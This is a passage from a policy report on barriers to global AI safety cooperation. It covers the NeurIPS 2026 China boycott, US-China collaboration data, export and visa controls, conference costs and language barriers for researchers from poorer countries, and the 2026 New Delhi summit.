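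Other researchers suggested moving the foundation out of the United States. Moving only the conference would not solve this problem, because sanctions law applies to the American foundation wherever it holds the conference, including Sydney, the site of the main 2026 meeting.

### What happened to the boycott

Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, says the CCF accepted the organisers' explanation and did not join the boycott. However, the CCF had called for a boycott two days before the apology, and seems to have dropped the call once NeurIPS corrected the rule.

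The Wire China reported in April that CAST was keeping its measures, and CAST does not seem to have reversed them since. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to conferences in China and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars. It also stopped accepting papers from NeurIPS 2026 as *representative achievements*, the best work that applicants list when they apply for CAST projects.

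These measures apply only to one year's conference and to CAST's own money, which is narrower than some headlines suggest. CAST said it would still recognise the influence of a NeurIPS paper if a Chinese national society had evaluated it fairly, and universities were free to keep counting the papers. The CCF's threat to change its list might have affected careers more, but the CCF never carried it out.

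Researchers may avoid a conference even without an official ban. Submissions were due in May, so researchers had to decide whether to submit soon after CAST took its position. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because co-authors in other places and companies had different priorities.

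Nobody seems to have published a count of Chinese papers or participants at NeurIPS 2026, which opens on 6 December. The boycott was not total, since the organising committee still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. The paper count can be compared with the 2,152 papers whose first authors worked in China in 2025. CAST's measures will be one likely reason if that number falls sharply, but they may have discouraged some people even if it rises, because Chinese submissions were growing fast before the dispute.

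In the longer term, the boycott could strengthen conferences in China. Within weeks, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the events more competitive. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, saw the boycott as a sign that China could increasingly manage advanced AI research alone. If Chinese researchers move their best work to meetings that few foreigners attend, Western researchers will find it harder to learn what Chinese laboratories know about dangerous capabilities.

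### How much American and Chinese researchers work together

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, published two months before the dispute, provides the most direct recent measure of cooperation. Reporter Will Knight used OpenAI's coding model Codex to search the author details of every NeurIPS paper for American and Chinese institutions.

| NeurIPS | Papers | With both American and Chinese institutions | Share |
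|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,497 | 134 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 5,290 | 141 | 2.7% |

The number of joint papers rose by 5% while the conference grew by 18%. The fall in their share is small enough to be chance, so Knight's description of it as "fairly constant" is fair. Joint papers made up 2.7% of the 2025 conference. About 2,370 papers there had an author in China, and only around 6% of those also had one in America. The two counts used different methods, but even with a large error, more than nine in ten of the papers with an author in China would have no American co-author.

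Knight warned that AI models make "surprisingly stupid mistakes" and checked as many results by hand as possible. His figures on shared technology look less reliable than his count of joint papers. He found the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 292 papers with Chinese authors, which is almost certainly too few. Meta's Llama models were important to 106 papers with Chinese authors, and Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with American authors. These figures at least show that researchers use each other's work without meeting.

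Across the whole field of AI, researchers in the US and China wrote more than 46,000 papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). But these two countries have the most researchers, so they would probably have the most joint papers even if their researchers tended to avoid each other.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) allowed for this in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* by comparing actual collaborations and citations with randomly rearranged ones. On that measure, the United States and China have long been moving apart, and other countries' research has clustered around them as two poles. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who studied 1.4 million publications over 25 years, also found two clusters. She told The Wire China that the US-China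 partnership in AI had peaked in 2019.

The two countries are not simply withdrawing from foreign contact. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) puts the share of AI papers with several institutions at about 60% and the share with international collaboration at 29.9%. Even if the 29.9% is a share of the multi-institution papers only, about 18% of all AI papers would be international collaborations, several times the US-China share at NeurIPS. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough.

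The decline could reduce research quality. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study of more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers, found that the two countries' joint research has more impact than the work each does without the other. This doesn't prove that working together made the papers better, because strong groups may choose each other as partners. The study also found that most AI scientists who move to China come from the United States, that most who move to the United States come from China, and that they often keep working with people in the country they left. Restricting migration may therefore also reduce joint research years later.

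American policy has made some researchers afraid of contact with Chinese institutions, even when it is legal. The first Trump administration launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage, but it ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* cites a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, in which more than 42% of those of Chinese descent in America said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether to even give a talk at a Chinese university.

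Colleagues, as well as governments, can cause offence. In December 2024 a NeurIPS keynote speaker apologised, in a post for the MIT Media Lab, for an example that had hurt Chinese researchers. An apology can repair that kind of harm but cannot remove the fear of a federal investigation.

### Export and travel controls

American export rules generally exempt published research and basic research that scientists intend to publish. An American and a Chinese professor can therefore write most kinds of AI paper together without a licence. They may need one to exchange unpublished technical details, restricted software or equipment. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reports that sanctions stop hundreds of Chinese universities and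 companies from legally buying a wide range of advanced American technology.

The tightest controls are on chips. The United States limits which AI chips companies may sell to China, but Chinese laboratories have been able to use chips in overseas data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips overseas, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

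These rules govern computing power rather than scientific contact, but they can still complicate a joint experiment. If an American team runs a test on a large cluster, its Chinese partners may be unable to repeat it, and a result that only one side can check will do little to build trust.

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed similar export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology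 would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The exemptions in both countries let researchers discuss published work fairly freely. A shared test of an unreleased model would reveal more about future AI risks, but it could need approval from two governments.

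China also restricts people's movements. Reuters reported in March that two executives of Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents, could not leave the country while regulators reviewed its $2 billion sale to Meta. In late April the National Development and Reform Commission blocked the deal, according to Zhang (2026). An engineer with valuable knowledge might now hesitate to take a job or attend a private meeting abroad. But the case concerned ownership of a company, so it doesn't show that China generally stops AI researchers from travelling.

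### Misunderstanding and conflicting values

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that mistrust between China and the West owes more to misunderstanding, and less to conflicting values, than many people suppose. The paper drew on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, several of whom knew of meetings about Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese participants. Two of the five authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng Yi, later led the World Internet Conference's work on AI safety.

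Their clearest example is the translation of a goal the Chinese government set in 2017, to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world by 2030". Some English versions had "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that China planned to dominate the AI industry by 2030 and that its government had said so.

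Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also thought many Westerners had an outdated view of privacy in China, where regulators had banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet data-protection standards. Chinese scholars often treated American attitudes to privacy as typical of the West and overlooked Europe's stricter laws. Westerners are more likely to make such errors because many leading Chinese researchers read English, while few leading Western researchers read Chinese.

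The second half of their argument is that people can cooperate even when their values do conflict. People don't need common rules for every use of AI, and they can support the same rule for different reasons. A Buddhist and a Western liberal may both defend human rights while disagreeing about humanity's place in the universe. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*.

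Critics worry that such agreements can end up requiring nothing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a rule supported by several traditions should be more robust than one that depends on a single philosophy. This is plausible for a specific rule, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It is less plausible for a word like "privacy", which two governments can both endorse while giving different priority to security.

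They recommended four remedies:

- joint research on questions that need knowledge from both regions
- good translations of important papers and policy documents
- major conferences that move between continents
- exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers

The NeurIPS dispute is a fairly good test of the argument. It began with a misunderstanding, which NeurIPS corrected within four days. This satisfied the CCF, but CAST kept its measures even though it knew that the ban on Huawei had been a mistake. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the organising committee, wrote afterwards, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." He was describing a real dependence that a better translation would not have removed.

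Ó hÉigeartaigh has also described a cause of mistrust other than misunderstanding. He told Gabbott that if there was a race, it was between American technology companies, and that he was concerned about people using the need to stay ahead of China to justify moving too fast. If companies benefit from exaggerating the Chinese threat, they may replace one corrected exaggeration with another.

The 2020 paper gives examples of misunderstandings but doesn't estimate how much mistrust they cause, so its comparison of misunderstanding with conflicting values rests on judgement. It also acknowledges leaving out much about political tension and unequal power. It predicts that agreement on values will matter more as AI becomes more capable, since developers will have to decide which values a very powerful system should follow. Its remedies are therefore more convincing as a way to make technical cooperation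 possible than as a solution to the rivalry itself.

### The security case against cooperation

Critics of cooperation can accept everything in the 2020 paper and still object that safety research may help a rival build stronger AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as alignment research and then helped turn language models into popular products. Methods that make models follow instructions more reliably are useful to both companies and armies.

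Testing can also leak knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need questions that draw out its full ability and people who can recognise a dangerous answer. A partner who sees the questions and answers may learn something about weapons, and may also learn how to get around a safeguard by seeing how it works.

Working with Chinese partners also raises military concerns. In 2019, The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China* described concern among American researchers about military uses of joint work. More recently, Reuters reported that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted AI chips, in an article listed by the Hoover Institution. An American partner can't easily check what happens to the results of joint research, even if the Chinese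 researcher is a civilian with no military purpose. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work.

How much a leak would matter depends on what the rival could already get elsewhere. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can restrict access to hardware but that software spreads too easily to be fully separated. Chinese developers can already read published American safety papers, so writing another one together gives away little. Leaking an existing method could at most close their lag of a few months, although a company that expects to earn billions during those months would consider this a significant loss.

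Refusing to share methods also creates safety risks. If an American laboratory knew how to fix the weak safeguards of a model like Kimi K3 and kept the method secret, people outside China would be at risk of cyberattacks too. Security concerns are therefore a strong reason to withhold methods that mainly increase a model's abilities, but a weak reason to withhold those that mainly prevent accidents or misuse. Many methods do both, so general arguments for or against "safety cooperation" rarely settle whether a particular method should be shared.

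### How freely Chinese experts can speak

Cooperation on risk is less useful if one side cannot speak honestly. Scientists in China have had more room to discuss AI ethics, at least since 2019, than Jeffrey Ding suggested that year. Ding, a specialist on Chinese AI who was then at Oxford, told The Christian Science Monitor that the debate was "completely off limits" for them. But the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published principles the same year calling for respect for human privacy, dignity and freedom, and China now has a large safety research community.

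Two Chinese industry leaders, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, have also spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence, safety evaluation and responsible deployment, according to a 2026 commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS). Its writer thinks China and the United States are beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. By contrast, Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes leading Chinese developers as treating AI as a means to economic growth, with general intelligence less central. Liang's and Tang's remarks suggest that this may be changing.

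Loss of control is a fairly safe subject for a Chinese scientist because the government's safety framework includes it. Criticism of state surveillance is much riskier. Gabbott notes that China's use of AI against minorities contradicts the principles it endorses, and a Chinese participant in a public dialogue would have trouble saying so. A scientist who learned of a serious accident at a state laboratory might also hesitate to tell foreigners.

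Americans also face some of this pressure. In The Wire China's report, a Chinese researcher and a professor at an American public university both spoke anonymously. The professor feared scrutiny for talking to colleagues in China about research that was already public. The two situations are not equivalent, though, because an American scientist can criticise the government's AI policy in a newspaper and usually keep working.

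Foreign researchers can partly allow for this by relying less on what people say in meetings and more on results they can reproduce. If a Chinese team reports that a method makes an open-weight model harder to jailbreak, a team in London can test the claim on its own computers, but it has no such way to check a laboratory's assurance that it has had no accidents.

### Which safety work rivals could share

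To separate safer topics for cooperation from more dangerous ones, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

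*Verification* means checking that another party is keeping its promises, for example that a company has not used more computing power to train a model than an agreement allows. Rivals have a reason to develop verification tools together, since neither would trust a monitoring device that the other had designed alone. The device must not reveal the model itself, because it could then be used for spying.

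*Protocols* are agreed procedures, such as how to report a serious incident or what to do when a model passes a danger threshold. Two laboratories can use the same reporting form without exchanging code. In 2020, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues similarly recommended that international groups develop frameworks for sharing research, expertise and datasets on AI safety. They expected it to be easier to agree on avoiding particular disasters than on a broader vision, because people everywhere value safety.

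Partners testing for dangerous capabilities could compare thresholds and overall scores while keeping their questions about pathogens or software flaws secret, but they would then have to take some of each other's results on trust. Tests for fraud or unsafe answers in different languages involve fewer secrets, and the safety institutes already run them jointly, though without China.

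## Visas, money, language and computing power

Visa refusals and travel costs are more likely than sanctions to keep most researchers outside the United States and China from joining discussions of AI risk. These researchers never have to consider a sanctions list, but a trip can cost more than they earn in half a year.

Suppose a doctoral student in Lagos wants to test whether language models' safeguards still work in Yoruba. Before a developer or a government acts on her results, she will probably have to learn the field, get computing time, publish, travel to a conference and meet people who might invite her to speak. Nigeria is far from the poorest country in Africa and its universities teach in English, so many researchers elsewhere have a harder time than she does.

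### Learning the field

Many potential researchers drop out long before university. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by age ten. In low-income countries, only 27% of people have internet access, compared with 67% worldwide.

Many of the top universities for AI are in the United States and Britain, and many AI degree courses are in English. Universities in poorer countries now offer more AI courses, but many lack advanced computers, current curricula and specialist teachers. Safety research is easier to start than research in most other sciences because most of its papers are free online. But students still need someone to tell them which problems are open and which have recently been solved.

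Going abroad to study solves this for the student but may not help her country. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, though this includes researchers from rich countries. A Nigerian researcher in London can't easily train students in Lagos, though she can still tell a developer what its model gets wrong in Yoruba.

### Getting computing time

The United States has almost half of the world's data centres, according to figures that Okolo and Raji cite. This is a crude measure of computing power, since a bank's server hall counts as much as a cluster for training frontier models. The American share of advanced AI chips is probably higher.

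How much the cost of computing power matters depends on the research. Forecasters expect training a leading model to cost $1 billion by 2027, which no university could pay, whether in Lagos or Boston. Testing a finished model is much cheaper. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, a student could put a thousand harmful prompts to a small open-weight model for perhaps $10. Retraining the model to refuse those prompts in Yoruba might take eight chips for three days, or 576 chip-hours, and cost $1,152, more than two months' income for a student on a stipend of $500 a month.

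A shortage of computing power therefore hinders her more in developing a fix than in finding a fault. It also limits how often she can repeat a test on newer models.

Sharing machines would help a good deal with work on this scale. One eight-chip machine in constant use could run about 120 three-day projects a year, and renting it for the year at the same rate would cost about $140,000. Machines sit idle between projects and stop during power cuts, but even at half that use, each project would cost about $2,300.

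Shared chips don't give researchers access to closed frontier models, however. That access depends on the company and its government, and an order like the American directive of June 2026 can suddenly make a safety test impossible to repeat.

### Publishing and reading across languages

The leading AI conferences review papers in English. This is a bigger problem for researchers in Tokyo, or in Dakar, where universities teach in French, than for those in Lagos or Nairobi. Language may be the largest barrier for Japanese researchers, who have good computers and can enter most countries without a visa.

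English-speaking researchers also miss out when work is published only in Chinese or Japanese. Other institutes could use the Japanese institute's jailbreaking results because they appeared in a joint report in English. If the team had published them only in Japanese, a developer in California might have kept assuming that the model was about equally safe in English and Japanese.

Official documents are easy to misread too. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a paper with "AI *anquan*" in its title might be about loss of control or stolen data. Foreign readers who always translate it as "safety" will overestimate how much Chinese work deals with severe risks, and those who always translate it as "security" will miss some of that work.

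Language models have made rough translation almost free, so the language barrier is a weaker reason not to read papers in other languages. But readers still have to know that a paper exists, and the safety institutes needed native speakers to check their translated prompts. Human translators are probably most useful for a short list of documents where exact terms matter, such as China's safety framework.

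Under a new rule, NeurIPS (2026) asks for a plain-language summary of at most 150 words for each accepted paper, which may incidentally help readers who struggle with English. For a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025, the summaries would total fewer than 800,000 words. A volunteer could use a language model to translate them into Japanese, Chinese or French in a day or two, and readers could then choose which papers deserve a proper translation.

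### Getting a visa

African countries have the highest refusal rates for short-stay visas to both the United States and Europe's Schengen area, according to 2025 figures in *Humillante* (Blanco Gracia, 2026), a report for the Spanish news agency EFE.

| Destination | Country | Applications refused |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Somalia | 83.5% |
| United States | South Sudan | 76.1% |
| United States | Gambia | 75.3% |
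| Schengen area | Nigeria | almost 58% |
| Schengen area | Burundi | 53.4% |
| Schengen area | Senegal | almost 52% |

The United States refused more than 60% of visitor visa applications from 19 African countries. The Schengen figures are grouped by the country where people applied, which is not always the country they come from.

Refusal rates vary more in South Asia. In 2024, Schengen consulates refused more than half of applications in Bangladesh, nearly half in Pakistan and about 15% in India, according to European Commission data. An Indian researcher is therefore much more likely to get a visa than a Pakistani one with the same paper.

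Marta Foresti, whose London-based LAGO Collective analysed the Schengen data, found that applicants from poorer countries are more likely to be refused. Consulates usually say they don't believe the applicant will go home. Some applicants do overstay, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that most refusals are mistakes. But a consulate that judges people largely by their country's income will turn away many who have a job and a family to return to.

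Visa applicants who are refused don't get back the fee, which is at least €90 for the Schengen area and $185 for the United States. Foresti calculated that refused Schengen applicants lost more than €157 million in 2025, including €63 million from Africa and €77 million from Asia. At €90 each, the African total implies about 700,000 refusals. Some applicants also have to fly to another country to reach a consulate.

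Visa delays have been a problem for AI conferences for years. The Logic's *Researchers still waiting on visas* describes people who still had no answer just before NeurIPS opened in Montreal in December 2018. Suvrit Sra, a professor at MIT, complained that Canada was taking more than two months to process visas for doctoral students who were due to present their work.

The next year, in Vancouver, the NeurIPS organisers gave the Canadian immigration department a list of the people they had invited. Canada still initially refused visas to about 30 participants in the workshop of Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers, according to a BBC report that Citi Newsroom republished. Most were from African countries. The organisers didn't know how many people were refused across the whole conference, because embassies make these decisions separately.

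American policy has become much stricter since then. In January 2026 the Trump administration imposed full or partial travel bans and visa restrictions on 36 countries, 29 of them African, according to Khaleej Times' *US visa restrictions threaten African contestants in Miss Universe 2026* (2026). Nigeria is one of them. *For African tech talents, the road to America is getting narrower* (Nwosu, 2026) found that the US was issuing fewer visas across the major categories and that Africa was among the worst affected.

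Established researchers can have visa trouble too. Zifan Wang, an AI scientist at Meta with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, had lived in the United States for about seven years when he visited his family in China. The United States then refused to renew the visa stamp he needed to return, and he moved to London, according to NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy*. Although Wang's case involved a work visa, a Chinese researcher in California who reads about it may hesitate to attend a conference in Beijing.

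Even authors who get a visa may get it too late to attend. NeurIPS told authors on 24 September 2026 whether it had accepted their papers, 73 days before the Sydney meeting opens on 6 December. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* advises Sydney attendees to apply at least six to eight weeks ahead. Authors had until 30 September to name a preferred site and learned where they would present only after that, which left them less than two weeks to apply eight weeks ahead.

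Workshop authors could wait until 29 September to hear whether their papers are accepted. NeurIPS warns that those who wait for acceptance before applying for a visa will very likely not get a decision in time. The organisers recommend buying a registration and applying early, but a student who does this must pay before she knows whether she has anything to present.

The same guidance suggests that applicants for an Australian visitor visa include evidence of earlier foreign travel and of attending similar events, but somebody going to a first conference may have neither. A researcher from Nairobi who has already been to Vancouver therefore looks less risky than an equally good one who has not, so one early refusal can make later ones more likely.

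By a rough calculation, visa refusals could keep more than half of a country's presenters away from a conference. NeurIPS accepted about 25% of submitted papers in 2025. At that rate, if researchers in Nigeria submitted 100 papers, 25 would get in. If all 25 presenters then applied to go to Paris and French officials refused them at the general rate for Nigerian applicants, only ten or eleven would arrive. This estimate is pessimistic, because authors with an invitation letter probably do better than the average applicant, but even a much smaller loss would matter.

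### Where the conferences meet

Moving a conference to another country is one way to avoid visa problems. In late 2018, while researchers were complaining about Canadian visas, the organisers of ICLR chose Addis Ababa for their 2020 meeting. It would have been the first of the largest AI conferences to meet in Africa, but the pandemic forced the organisers to hold it online. ICLR met in Africa three years later, in Kigali, Rwanda, where visitors can get visas on arrival.

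The table gives the sites since 2022 of the three largest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | New Orleans | Baltimore | online |
| 2023 | New Orleans | Honolulu | Kigali |
| 2024 | Vancouver | Vienna | Vienna |
| 2025 | San Diego and Mexico City | Vancouver | Singapore |
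| 2026 | Sydney, Atlanta and Paris | Seoul | Rio de Janeiro |

Seven of the 14 in-person meetings had their main site in the United States or Canada, and one was in Africa. None was in India, Japan or mainland China, although EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, met in Suzhou, China, in 2025.

An African venue doesn't make a conference cheap. ICLR's *Registration Levels* for the Kigali year start at $500 for students attending in person.

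It can also bring political trouble. Zambia was due to host RightsCon, a large meeting on human rights and technology, in May 2026, with more than 2,600 people expected in person. The American organisers cancelled it days before the opening, saying that China had pressed Zambia to exclude Taiwanese activists, according to AP's *Rights summit in Zambia is canceled after Chinese pressure* (2026). Zambia's government had said it was postponing the event to check whether the themes fitted national values. An AI safety meeting with Taiwanese researchers on the programme could run into the same problem in many countries that depend on Chinese investment.

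NeurIPS has tried using three sites at once for 2026. The table shows how NeurIPS (2026) divided the 102 accepted workshops and 13 invited speakers among them.

| Site | Workshops | Invited speakers | Visa problem for African researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 48 | 6 | Australia refused invited African scientists in 2025 |
| Paris | 28 | 4 | Schengen refusal rates above 50% in several countries |
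| Atlanta | 26 | 3 | American bans or restrictions on 29 African countries |

TRT Afrika's *Australia refuses visa to African researchers for bat conference* (2025) reports that Australia refused visas to eight scientists from Kenya, Uganda, India, Pakistan and Georgia who had been invited to the conference. Eight people are too few to estimate a refusal rate from, but the case suggests that an invitation from a respected scientific meeting is not always enough to get a visa.

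Three sites are better than Atlanta alone, because a Zambian or Iranian with no realistic chance of an American visa can ask for Sydney or Paris. But all three are in rich countries, and the student from Lagos needs a visa for any of them.

The rules for allocating places could also cause trouble. NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one place per accepted paper, for a presenter the authors name in advance. If too many people want the same site, the organisers assign places partly at random, taking need and preference into account. Neither the presenter nor the site can change once fixed. If France refuses the student a visa in November, a co-author with a German passport can't officially take over her poster.

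A shortage of places was not the main obstacle this year. After dealing with authors and the waiting lists, NeurIPS reopened registration for Sydney and Atlanta to the general public. More sites of the same kind would therefore help African researchers less than one site in a country they could enter easily.

### What a trip to Sydney costs

Comparable conferences charge students from $500, at ICLR, to €790, the late registration fee that ICAPS's *Conference Registration* lists for a 2026 conference on automated planning. The robotics conference RSS offered participants a studio near Sydney's convention centre at A$199 a night in July, and CSANZ's *Ibis Darling Harbour* lists a standard room nearby at A$330 in August. Rooms for NeurIPS may cost more because December is high season.

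The example below assumes that a return flight from Lagos or Nairobi costs $1,500 and a visa costs $150, which is between the Schengen and American fees. It uses exchange rates of 70 US cents to the Australian dollar and $1.15 to the euro.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Student registration | $500 | $910 |
| Seven nights in a hotel | $980 | $1,620 |
| Return flight | $1,500 | $1,500 |
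| Visa | $150 | $150 |
| Total | $3,130 | $4,180 |

The trip would cost a doctoral student living on $500 a month six to eight months' income, excluding meals. For a student on $1,000 a month, it would cost three to four months' income. Sharing a room would save a few hundred dollars, but the flight alone costs three months of the smaller stipend.

Travel grants vary in how well they deal with this. NeurIPS (2025) gave nearly 1,000 people free registration, up to seven hotel nights, or both, with priority for students and recent postdocs with papers. Because there were so many recipients, it did not pay for flights or reimburse expenses. The full award covers almost all the costs of an American student who can drive to the venue. In the Sydney example, it would be worth $1,480 to $2,530, and the student would still have to find $1,650 for the flight and visa.

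MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, puts fewer restrictions on its grants. In 2026 they were worth up to $2,500 and could cover travel, and the organisers gave priority to groups that included people from low- and lower-middle-income countries. The maximum grant costs the organisers about as much as the higher estimate for a full NeurIPS award, but a student from Lagos could spend it on the flight. Researchers could also apply before they knew whether the conference had accepted their paper.

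Trading firms sometimes offer better travel support than the conferences do. Citadel's *Conference Travel Grant* covers flights and a hotel for NeurIPS 2026, and the firm books both, so winners don't need $2,500 of available credit. Citadel presumably wants to meet people it might hire. It planned to notify applicants on 9 October, just before the eight-week mark for an Australian visa, and NeurIPS sent its own decisions on 10 October the year before. A student who waits for a funding decision before applying for a visa therefore has little time to spare.

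Grants can also disappear for political reasons, as Chinese researchers found when CAST stopped funding trips to NeurIPS during the sanctions dispute.

### Remote attendance and invitations

Attending online costs little. ICLR charged students $75 to $125 to attend its Kigali conference virtually. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) charged $40 to $60 for people who were not presenting a paper, according to IDSL Group's *Payment and Visa Information*. The NeurIPS virtual pass includes live streams, videos of the sessions and some way to interact with other participants, according to the conference's *Registration Instructions*.

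Conferences differ in whether authors can present remotely. NeurIPS expects the presenter to be at the assigned site. In 2025, EMNLP let authors present remotely for $100 on top of registration, half the charge for presenting in person, according to ACL's *2025 EMNLP Conference Registration*. Being able to present remotely helps an author who is refused a visa far more than a refund would.

Remote attendance works well for hearing talks, and people with weak English may find recordings easier to follow because they can pause them. It works less well for meeting people. Zimmer's *As Visa Difficulties Persist, Scientists Push for Change* describes a Russian student, Marina Dubova, whose poster was displayed at a conference in Montreal without her because Canada had refused her a visa. Passers-by could read her results but couldn't ask her questions or suggest working together.

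The best evidence that meetings matter comes from 2012, when a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual conference at the last minute. Fernanda Leite Lopez de Leon and Ben McQuillin compared papers from that year with papers from other years and conferences, and found that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by about five percentage points. They compared holding a conference with holding none, so a good online meeting might recover part of the benefit. They also measured citations, not invitations. Still, if missing one meeting makes a paper less visible, missing every meeting for ten years must harm a career considerably.

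Trading firms' behaviour points the same way. Citadel could interview every candidate by video, and it still requires grant winners to attend in person.

Invitations to speak or help organise usually go to people the organisers know or have heard speak. At NeurIPS 2026, the chairs of the main programme work at Harvard, Michigan, McGill, Berkeley and Google DeepMind. Two other organisers work at African institutions, one at IBM Research Africa and one at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa. They help run the events for under-represented groups and the education programme, but they don't choose the papers.

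Once invited, a researcher has to argue in English with native speakers. If a Japanese scientist takes ten seconds to form a sentence, the discussion may have moved on. UN meetings with interpreters cover six languages, including Chinese but not Japanese, Hindi or Kiswahili. Interpreters also don't attend the dinners where people often decide whom to invite next.

### Who pays for safety research

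No reliable count of AI safety grants by country seems to exist. Most of the money probably goes to the United States and Britain, because most of the specialist organisations are there.

Sorting grants by the recipient's address would not reliably show where people do the work. A grant to a charity in California may pay the salary of a researcher in Nairobi, and a grant to a Nigerian may pay for a year in London. A useful count would record where people do the work, who chose the topic and who owns the equipment after the grant ends.

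Money for widening participation in AI more generally is scarce. The NeurIPS foundation runs a programme for education and outreach projects, and in 2026 it chose six of 134 applications, about 4%. It is unlikely that nearly all of the other 128 were poor.

A funder with $140,000 could rent the shared eight-chip machine for a year or send roughly 35 to 45 people to Sydney. Renting the machine is probably better if the funder mainly wants to learn how models fail in Yoruba. To include Nigerians among the people who decide which failures to look for, it will have to pay for flights, even though some of those invited will not get visas.

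## India and Japan: institutions, research and priorities

Governments can get past some of these barriers by hosting meetings themselves. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process while chairing the G7 in 2023, and India hosted the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Japan works from inside the older groups of rich countries, while India is outside most of them and presents itself as a voice for the developing world.

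### The New Delhi summit

More than half a million people attended the New Delhi summit in person, according to the South Centre, while the Bletchley summit had about 150 delegates. These figures overstate the difference in scale because the New Delhi summit was open to the general public. But more than 100 countries and international organisations also sent delegations to New Delhi.

Reports differ on how many endorsed the declaration because the list kept growing. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, which explains the widely quoted figure of 88. The official text, posted by the Embassy of India, Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, including China, Japan, the United States and 12 African countries, along with the EU and a UN agricultural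 fund.

Rivals could more easily endorse the same text because it requires so little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "risk" and "safety" don't appear. In the roughly 100-word passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers agree that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important and recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. There is nothing about loss of control, weapons or cyberattack, whereas at Bletchley 28 countries had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

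AI companies made more specific promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names the signatories as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket). They committed to share anonymised, aggregated evidence of how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity, as IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* explains. They also committed to evaluate models in more languages and cultural settings.

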